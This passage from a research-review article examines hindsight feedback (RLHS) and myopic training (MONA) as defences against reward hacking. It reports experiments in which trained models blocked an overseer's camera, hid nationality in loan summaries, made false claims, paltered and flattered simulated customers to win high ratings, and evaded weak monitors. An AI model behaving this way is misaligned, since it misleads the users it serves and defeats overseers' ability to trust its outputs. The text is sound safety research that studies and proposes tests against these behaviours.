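| Loans | Hid nationality in the summary and scored almost perfectly | Scored about as well as possible without nationality |
| Camera | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one block |

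In the loan experiment, the ordinary model's summaries did not mention nationality but conveyed it through their tone. They described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. To confirm that nationality was responsible, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA-trained model's did not change.

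The tests are small, and the researchers designed them to make cheating easy to observe. Both language tasks had only two steps. In the programming task, the researchers told the model at the start to act like a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. In one run of the loan task, they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the results stayed much the same. The monitor's feedback therefore had little effect there, and the loan task is better evidence for the value of the short horizon than for that of an overseer's forecasts.

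The grid game tests forecasts more directly. As the researchers made the overseer's forecast less accurate, the player needed a longer horizon to do well, but longer horizons made the player more likely to block the camera. Even with a very inaccurate forecast, the player could do well without cheating at some intermediate horizon.

### Doubts about short horizons

Critics of myopic training, as researchers call training on one step at a time, think it gives up too much. An overseer who must approve each step in advance has to understand why it will work, rather than just recognize a good result afterward. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback and give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer approving each move in advance would probably have rejected it.

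The critics also doubt that a short training horizon produces short-term thinking. For any approval function $M(s,a)$, one can construct a reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

for which $M$ is exactly the long-run value of each action. The same behavior is then best under both kinds of training. An assistant that earns approval for its effect on a user's career must still reason about the user's career, and that reasoning could include how to influence people. Defenders answer that people make less dangerous mistakes when approving single steps than when writing a reward for a system to maximize over a long period. For a harmful plan to succeed under MONA, the overseer has to approve of every step it needs.

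The mathematical equivalence is correct, but it doesn't specify where the approval comes from. If the approval reflects only what an overseer understands and endorses, a plan the overseer can't follow earns nothing extra. If it reflects real results, one-step training can reward the same manipulation as ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that MONA offers no guarantee. Every step of a harmful plan might look good to the overseer, or a single step might commit the assistant to such a plan.

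### The conflict with hindsight feedback

MONA relies on an evaluator's forecast, which hindsight feedback is meant to replace. In discussing RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues describe sycophancy as a single-step hack that hindsight feedback may reduce, but they warn that judging by outcomes can bring back hacks over several steps. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it will be safer to keep using foresight and improve overseers' judgment in other ways. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to need it.

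Some of the conflict disappears because MONA relies on an overseer's forecast, and the overseer could check the chatbot's claim about 8K, which the customer can't. But if confident writing makes even experts too optimistic about advice whose value depends on later events, MONA will reinforce confident writing just as ordinary RLHF does.

Overseers could improve their forecasts by studying how past advice turned out, but outcomes would then influence their approval again. If the records come from the same assistant, advice that succeeded by changing users will look like good advice. Records of advice from human experts would pose less of this risk, because nobody trained those experts to maximize the assistant's reward.

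### Whether simulated outcomes escape the objection

Hindsight simulation can still have this problem, even though it doesn't change any real person during training. The assistant later uses what it has learned on real people, and all the users in Williams and colleagues' experiments were simulated too.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a method much like hindsight simulation in the loan task. They had a separate, frozen model make a decision from each summary, then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The model in training optimized only one step and couldn't coordinate with its own later decisions. It still learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which led the frozen model to decide by nationality. If a simulated customer took the frozen model's place, the assistant could similarly learn which words push the customer toward high-scoring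 actions.

The harm this does depends on the score. In the loan task, the score rewarded decisions based on nationality. In Liang and colleagues' shop, steering a customer toward a suitable television is good advice. The danger is greater when the score is the simulated user's final opinion, because the assistant may have changed that opinion during the conversation.

Farquhar and colleagues rank different sources of approval, roughly from safest to riskiest:

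| How the overseer scores an action | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Predicts how useful it will be | The overseer may misjudge a single step |
| Asks a prediction market or research team | Forecasters may predict a high score without noticing that it comes from cheating |
| Continues the task personally in a simulation | The assistant may steer the overseer's next actions |
| Lets the assistant continue in a simulation | Much the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the assistant can't exploit anything the simulation leaves out |
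| Observes the real outcome | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

RLHS uses simulated users whose requirements the developer writes in advance, so the assistant can't gain by making them easier to please. Follow-ups with real users lack this protection. Fixing the requirements protects only the measure of success, and the assistant can still exploit errors in the simulator. If the simulation leaves out a harm, such as growing dependence on the assistant, training won't discourage it.

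### Outcome measures the assistant cannot touch

With real users, the developer should choose the measure before the conversation and make sure the assistant can't alter it. For an AI tutor, this could be an exam that the school chose in advance and marks independently. A separate system should send follow-up surveys, and the assistant shouldn't know who will receive one or when. The assistant should also be unable to edit records, contact the people who confirm results, or discuss ratings with users.

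Even an independent measure of success can leave out harm done in achieving it, so the developer should measure that harm too. If a tutor improves a student's exam result by frightening them into studying all night, the school's marking will be accurate but won't show the harm.

### Judging by the user's earlier standards

Before the assistant gives advice, the developer can ask users what they want and what they would regret, then judge the outcome by those answers. Alice's return to unhealthy food would then count as a failure, even though she now approves of it.

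But people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that always judged its actions by Charlie's earlier wishes would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was the best action in many situations.

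Since no rule works everywhere, the developer can reward only the cases in which the earlier and later standards agree:

| By earlier standards | By present standards | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Reward the advice |
| Bad | Bad | Penalize the advice |
| Bad | Good | Leave it out of training and check whether the assistant changed the user's mind |
| Good | Bad | Leave it out of training and ask the user what changed |

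Under this rule, Alice's assistant gets no reward for soothing her. But an assistant that helps someone like Charlie reach a better view of himself gets no reward for that either. For therapy and education, where the purpose is often to change the user, the developer would need independent experts to judge whether the change was good.

### Limiting the horizon

A developer can also choose a horizon between MONA's single step and a whole series of conversations. Farquhar and colleagues suggest adding up the immediate rewards from step $i$ to step $i+M$, then relying on the overseer's forecast:

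$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^{I}(s_j,a_j) + r^{A}(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})\Big].$$

Unlike discounting, a limit on the horizon gives no weight to rewards beyond it. Its proponents advise keeping each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and any harm within it is tolerable.

A developer training an assistant that gives advice could treat each conversation as one step. The assistant would be rewarded for a practice interview based on how well the user did in the next real interview, but not on how generously the user rated later conversations. Making the user dependent on it would then earn the assistant no extra reward from those later conversations. It could still manipulate the user within a conversation, so the other safeguards remain necessary.

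Shortening the horizon to limit manipulation, for example by scoring each turn separately, may make the assistant less helpful. In experiments with simulated users, *UserRL* (2025) found that scoring whole conversations worked better than assigning different rewards to individual turns. A developer can still use results from beyond the shorter horizon to decide whether to release a version, even without using them as a reward.

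### Auditing vulnerable groups

Average results can hide manipulation that targets a few people. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and the assistant manipulates them in one of every ten conversations. Only one conversation in 500 is manipulative, so an auditor would have to read about 1,500 random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the auditor could select conversations with vulnerable users, about 30 would be enough.

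Identifying these users in real data may be difficult and intrusive, so the developer should also test the assistant with invented users. Following the loan experiment, an auditor could send the same request several times and change only the background, so that one user seems independent and another seems lonely or easily persuaded. The replies should differ in ways that help the vulnerable user, such as by giving a clearer warning. If the assistant instead leaves out risks, flatters the user or discourages contact with other people, the developer should stop the release.

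The developer should keep some of these tests out of training, because an assistant trained to pass every audit may learn to manipulate people in ways the audits don't detect. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind. When an audit finds manipulation, the developer should correct the reward that encouraged it and check the new version with tests that weren't used to make the correction.

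## Testing whether hindsight training reduces misleading behavior

Audits can detect an assistant that misleads people, but they don't show whether hindsight training would have prevented the behavior. To find out, researchers have to train two copies of the same base model, one on immediate feedback and one on hindsight feedback, and keep everything else the same. They should also test the original base model, because the hindsight copy could be more honest than the other copy but still less honest than the base model.

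The researchers should then count false claims and omissions by comparing what the assistant said with the information it had. They should measure outcomes with real people, who may misunderstand advice that simulated users follow easily. Some test tasks should differ from the training tasks, since an assistant that has learned to be careful when advising people about televisions may still mislead them about pensions.

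The published tests of RLHS meet some of these conditions.

### Results with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and report that it served users better than immediate feedback in all three. The figures below are for the shop, where each assistant learned from 10,000 comparisons made by the 70-billion-parameter model. Simulated customers rated their satisfaction from one to five stars, which the researchers rescaled to run from −1 to 1. On the utility scale, an unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no purchase scores 0. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

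| Algorithm | Training feedback | Satisfaction, rescaled | Satisfaction in stars | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | 4.9 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 3.8 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | 4.9 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 3.7 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of these customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They still gave the assistant almost five stars. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell, as Goodhart's law predicts.

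Hindsight training lowered satisfaction by more than a star under both algorithms. Liang and colleagues write that it keeps satisfaction high, and four stars out of five is a respectable rating. Some of the drop is probably because an honest assistant sometimes has to tell customers that the shop has nothing for them. A developer who used ratings to choose between the versions trained with and without hindsight would pick the one that misleads people.

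With immediate feedback, PPO left customers significantly worse off than DPO did. This may be because PPO lets the assistant try new answers during training, so it can find more ways to get high scores from the reward model.

### Real people in the simulated shop

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the US to shop in 10 scenarios chosen at random from a test set of 1,200. Each person used one of two Llama-3-8B assistants, one trained with DPO on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback. Participants could ask about the price and the feature they needed. After buying something or leaving, they rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase had the feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

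| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (share of buyers returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

People's immediate ratings of the two assistants hardly differ. With about 100 people per assistant, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.3 stars, so these ratings could not be used to tell the helpful assistant from the harmful one. The large drop in satisfaction among simulated customers did not appear here either, although the simulated figures above are for a different base model.

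The averages and standard deviations for utility allow a rough estimate of what people did. If few buyers lost points for overpaying, about 47% of the people with the first assistant bought something unsuitable, compared with about 6% of those with the second. Around 45% of the second group bought nothing, about twice the share in the first group.

That difference makes the regret figures harder to interpret. Only buyers could return an item, and the more honest assistant had already talked many people out of a bad purchase, so the two groups of buyers differed. Utility is the fairer comparison because it includes everyone.

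People's immediate ratings of the assistant trained on hindsight were significantly correlated with their utility, but their ratings of the other assistant were not. If this holds up, immediate ratings become more informative once an assistant has stopped misleading people, and a developer might need hindsight feedback less often after the first round of training. But the researchers tested each correlation separately, and finding that only one was significant doesn't prove that the two differ.

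The most direct evidence about honesty is a count of false claims. The assistant trained on immediate feedback made false claims in 8 of 10 scenarios, and the one trained on hindsight feedback made none. With only 10 scenarios, the second assistant's true rate could still be as high as about 26%.

The small number of scenarios affects the other results too. The researchers had generated the assistants' replies in advance, so the 10 people who met the same assistant in the same scenario drew on the same replies. The significance tests nevertheless appear to treat all 200 people as independent. When $m$ people share a scenario and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the sample is worth less by a factor of

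$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If $\rho$ were 0.5, this factor would be 5.5, and 100 people would provide about as much information as 18. The confidence interval for the 0.59 gain in utility would then widen from 0.4–0.8 to 0.1–1.1. Hindsight training probably helped these customers, but the study is too small to show by how much.

The purchases were also hypothetical. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes and learned the result from the product list instead of waiting for a television to arrive. The study therefore tests real people's decisions without real delayed outcomes. It also left out the untrained base model.

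### The kinds of misleading behavior that RLHF increases

The count of false claims doesn't cover answers that mislead people without saying anything untrue. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied these as well. Its title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. The paper compared the assistants that the RLHS project had trained on immediate feedback with their base models.

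In 3,600 shop scenarios, they controlled what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted in the cheapest product. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it:

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
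| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the information was missing, 62.3% of the base model's responses stated this, compared with 9.7% after RLHF. Checking only for contradictions with the product list would miss most of this change, because a claim about an unspecified feature doesn't contradict the list.

The trained model had not forgotten the facts. The researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about each feature and took the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They then measured how closely its claims to customers followed these beliefs:

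$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |\,\text{correlation between belief and claim}\,|.$$

RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model's beliefs remained about as accurate, but its statements reflected them less reliably. The index is a poor measure of honesty on its own, because an assistant that always said the opposite of what it believed would score 0, the same as a perfectly honest one. Tests of hindsight training that use the index should also report whether the correlation between the assistant's beliefs and statements is positive or negative.

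A language model then checked the shop conversations for four kinds of misleading language:

- Empty rhetoric sounds good but has no content, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure."
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "studies suggest our product may help."
- Paltering uses true statements to create a false impression. For example, an assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk.
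- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

To estimate how much harm each kind did, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts a customer's utility from which kinds appeared in the conversation:

| Kind | Increase after RLHF | Associated change in utility, before RLHF | Associated change in utility, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
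| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Paltering increased the most and became the most harmful, so an assistant could pass a test that checks only for false statements and still badly mislead customers. However, the linear model doesn't account for whether the shop had anything suitable. Assistants may palter mostly when the shop has nothing suitable, in which case some of the apparent harm comes from the poor selection.

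The labels are also subjective. Human raters' agreement with each other was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The model's labels matched the majority of raters 70 to 90% of the time, and every time when at least 80% of the raters agreed. The labels are therefore reliable only for clear cases.

The main experiments in *Machine Bullshit* don't include the assistants trained on hindsight feedback, so they show what immediate feedback makes worse but not whether hindsight feedback fixes it. There is some reason to expect it to fix only part of the problem because, as the dishwasher example showed, customers don't discover what the assistant left out about the products they didn't buy.

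### Results outside the shop

The researchers also tested both assistants, which had been trained only in the shop, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. According to Liang and colleagues, hindsight training made the models more accurate than their base models, while training on immediate feedback made them less accurate. The published version adds two more benchmarks: HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognizes made-up content, and TrustLLM, which covers truthfulness, safety and other qualities. They report that RLHS did better than the alternatives on all three benchmarks and call this strong generalization.

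That description overstates what the benchmarks measure. On TruthfulQA, the models chose from a list of answers. *Machine Bullshit* measured belief in a similar way, and its main finding was that an assistant's claims to customers can differ from its beliefs. Even a large gain in multiple-choice accuracy could therefore leave the amount of misleading advice unchanged. The benchmarks also provide evidence that hindsight training in the shop didn't damage the models' grasp of facts elsewhere.

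The effects of immediate feedback were also weaker outside the shop. Liang and colleagues tested the RLHF-trained models on 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of assistant, and the four kinds of misleading language increased by about 8 to 10%, compared with 27 to 58% in the shop. On political questions the increases were about 4 to 10%. If the benefits of hindsight training are also smaller outside the training setting, a developer would have to train on many kinds of advice to improve all of them substantially.

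### Hindsight or added facts?

RLHS gives the evaluator both the result of the customer's decision and a fact about the product that the evaluator didn't have before, for example that the television displays only 4K. The improvement may come mostly from the new fact.

Let $F$ be the facts that someone could have looked up when the assistant gave its advice, $A$ what the user did, and $\varepsilon$ everything that nobody could have known at the time. The outcome is

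$$O = g(F, A, \varepsilon).$$

For someone who takes an online course, $\varepsilon$ includes an illness in the third week and whether the teaching style turns out to suit them. The shop example has no $\varepsilon$ because the product list and the customer's choice determine whether the purchase is suitable. An evaluator with the list could therefore work out the result without simulation.

The evaluators who gave immediate feedback did not have the list. Their prompt contained the prices, the customer's requirement and the two conversations, but none of the hidden features. The instructions for rating satisfaction were to give one star for misleading or incorrect information and five for clear and accurate answers. Customers gave the misleading assistants almost five stars because they could not recognize the false claims. If they had seen the list, they would probably have marked those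 claims down under the same instructions.

It is less clear what information the simulator had. Liang and colleagues write that the method has no privileged information about real outcomes, but in their notation summary they describe what the customer observes after the product arrives as "revealed product features."

The results suggest that the evaluator did receive facts from the list. A simulator without them, like the earlier one that assumes 70% of televisions are suitable, would give the assistant no reason to tell the truth about a particular television. Refusing every sale would score 0, and customers did badly when the assistants trained on immediate feedback recommended products regardless of the facts. The assistants trained on hindsight therefore probably could not have improved to a positive average unless the simulated results reflected the real specifications. The assistant's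 own small model also worked well as a simulator, which is unsurprising if it only had to report an entry from the list.

Liang and colleagues found a small difference between partial and oracle hindsight, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. Both groups of evaluators learned whether the purchase met the requirement, so the comparison shows only that further facts had little effect.

The shop experiments lack a comparison with immediate ratings from evaluators who have the product list but no simulated result. If an assistant trained on these ratings did as well as one trained with RLHS, the shop results would be evidence for the value of informing evaluators rather than of hindsight. A developer with a product list could then give it to the evaluators, or have a program check the assistant's claims against it, instead of building and validating a simulator.

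For factual questions, checking answers against known facts during training can reduce false claims without simulated consequences. *TruthRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters for truthfulness, then tested them on four sets of questions. They gave false answers less often than models trained with several other methods, including RLHF, and the difference was especially clear on questions that hardly any model could answer. But most advice has no reference answer to check against, and the study didn't compare its method with hindsight feedback.

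Hindsight may still be useful when evaluators already have the facts, because they don't always use them. Reading eight features for each of three products takes more effort than reading that the television displays only 4K. Similarly, Liang and colleagues argue that an evaluator without mathematical expertise can understand that a proof failed in a new case even if they couldn't have found the flaw. Hindsight would then help by presenting facts in a form that is easier to use, but the shop experiments don't measure this benefit separately.

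### What other researchers have tested

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of RLHS. No published study appears to have tested its effect on misleading behavior with a model released in 2026, or with outcomes that real people later experienced. The evidence that hindsight training reduces misleading behavior therefore comes from one research group and two small models, the newer of which dates from 2024. Current models might be less affected by a bad reward, or they might find subtler ways to score well on it.

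The closest work on real delayed outcomes is *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). Its reward model predicts several kinds of user behavior at several later times. If the assistant starts to game one of these predictions, the developer can see which one and penalize the gaming. The paper contrasts this approach with earlier work that trained on users' predicted positive reactions. That training improved results in a live product but also created pressure toward reward hacking. Measuring later behavior can't replace counting false claims, because a user who still believes a false claim may keep using the product.

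*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) didn't use hindsight feedback, but it is useful for planning a better test. It compared a model trained on simulated interviews with its base model. In 256 cases designed to provoke unsafe behavior, training more than halved how often the model underestimated the urgency of a patient's condition, though the trained model still missed some serious risks hidden behind harmless complaints. When psychiatrists played the patients and graded the transcripts, training helped in the same clinical categories as in the simulated tests, but by different amounts. The researchers conclude that simulated tests can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are or show which cases one does better on.

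### A test that separates facts from outcomes

To find out what each kind of information contributes, researchers need a task in which the facts don't determine the outcome, such as advising students on online courses. The assistant has a list of each course's price, workload and prerequisites, while students can see only the titles. Six weeks later, the researchers record each student's mark on an exam that the course provider sets and grades.

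The researchers would train several versions of one current model on the same number of cases, with evaluators who give numerical scores. Each version's evaluators would receive the conversation plus different information:

| Version | What its evaluators see besides the conversation |
|---|---|
| Immediate | Nothing |
| Facts | The course list |
| Uninformed simulation | A result from a simulator without the list |
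| Informed simulation | A result from a simulator with the list |
| Facts and simulation | The course list and the informed simulator's result |
| Facts and real outcome | The course list and a real student's exam result |

The conversations should come from students who took the advice, so that every version can learn from the same cases. The simulators shouldn't read the conversations, for the reasons given earlier. The comparisons then separate the explanations:

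| Comparison | What a better result for the first version would mean |
|---|---|
| Facts against immediate | Evaluators lacked information they could have looked up |
| Uninformed simulation against immediate | Simulated consequences help even without new facts |
| Informed simulation against facts | Evaluators use facts better when they see them as consequences |
| Facts and simulation against facts | Simulated outcomes add something to the facts |
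| Facts and real outcome against facts and simulation | The simulator misses things that matter to students |

Researchers should train each version several times, because two runs of the same method can differ by chance. They could also train a version that loses points for each false claim an automatic checker finds. Shapira and colleagues note that penalizing sycophancy directly is fairly simple with a reliable detector, and that the harder question is whether the assistant keeps the other benefits of preference training. Penalizing false claims raises the same question, so the test should also measure how often each version fails to recommend a suitable course.

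To count misleading answers, the researchers can use the three conditions from *Machine Bullshit*, in which a fact is favorable, unfavorable or missing. For omissions, they should list in advance the facts that would change a sensible student's choice, then check whether the assistant mentioned them. People can agree more easily on whether a fact was mentioned than on what counts as paltering. Detecting a drop in false claims from 20% to 15% takes about 900 independent conversations per version, which should cover hundreds of different scenarios.

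Some test conversations should put the assistant under pressure, for example by having it serve both the user and a company with other interests. In *Machine Bullshit*, this conflict increased all four kinds of misleading language. Asking models to reason before answering also increased empty rhetoric and paltering, which is a reason to test current models with reasoning switched on.

The final comparison has to use new students, randomly assigned to the versions. Distinguishing a 55% pass rate from a 50% one takes about 1,560 outcomes per version, so testing all six versions and the base model would take nearly 11,000. It would be cheaper to count each version's false claims and omissions with simulated students first, then test only the base model, the immediate version and the two or three best of the others with real students. The simulation would rank the versions, and the trial with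 real students would measure the size of the benefit.

Researchers could compare facts with informed simulation in the existing shop without waiting for any of this. They would need to add the product list to the immediate evaluator's prompt and train one more assistant, which would take less than a week at the speeds reported for RLHS.
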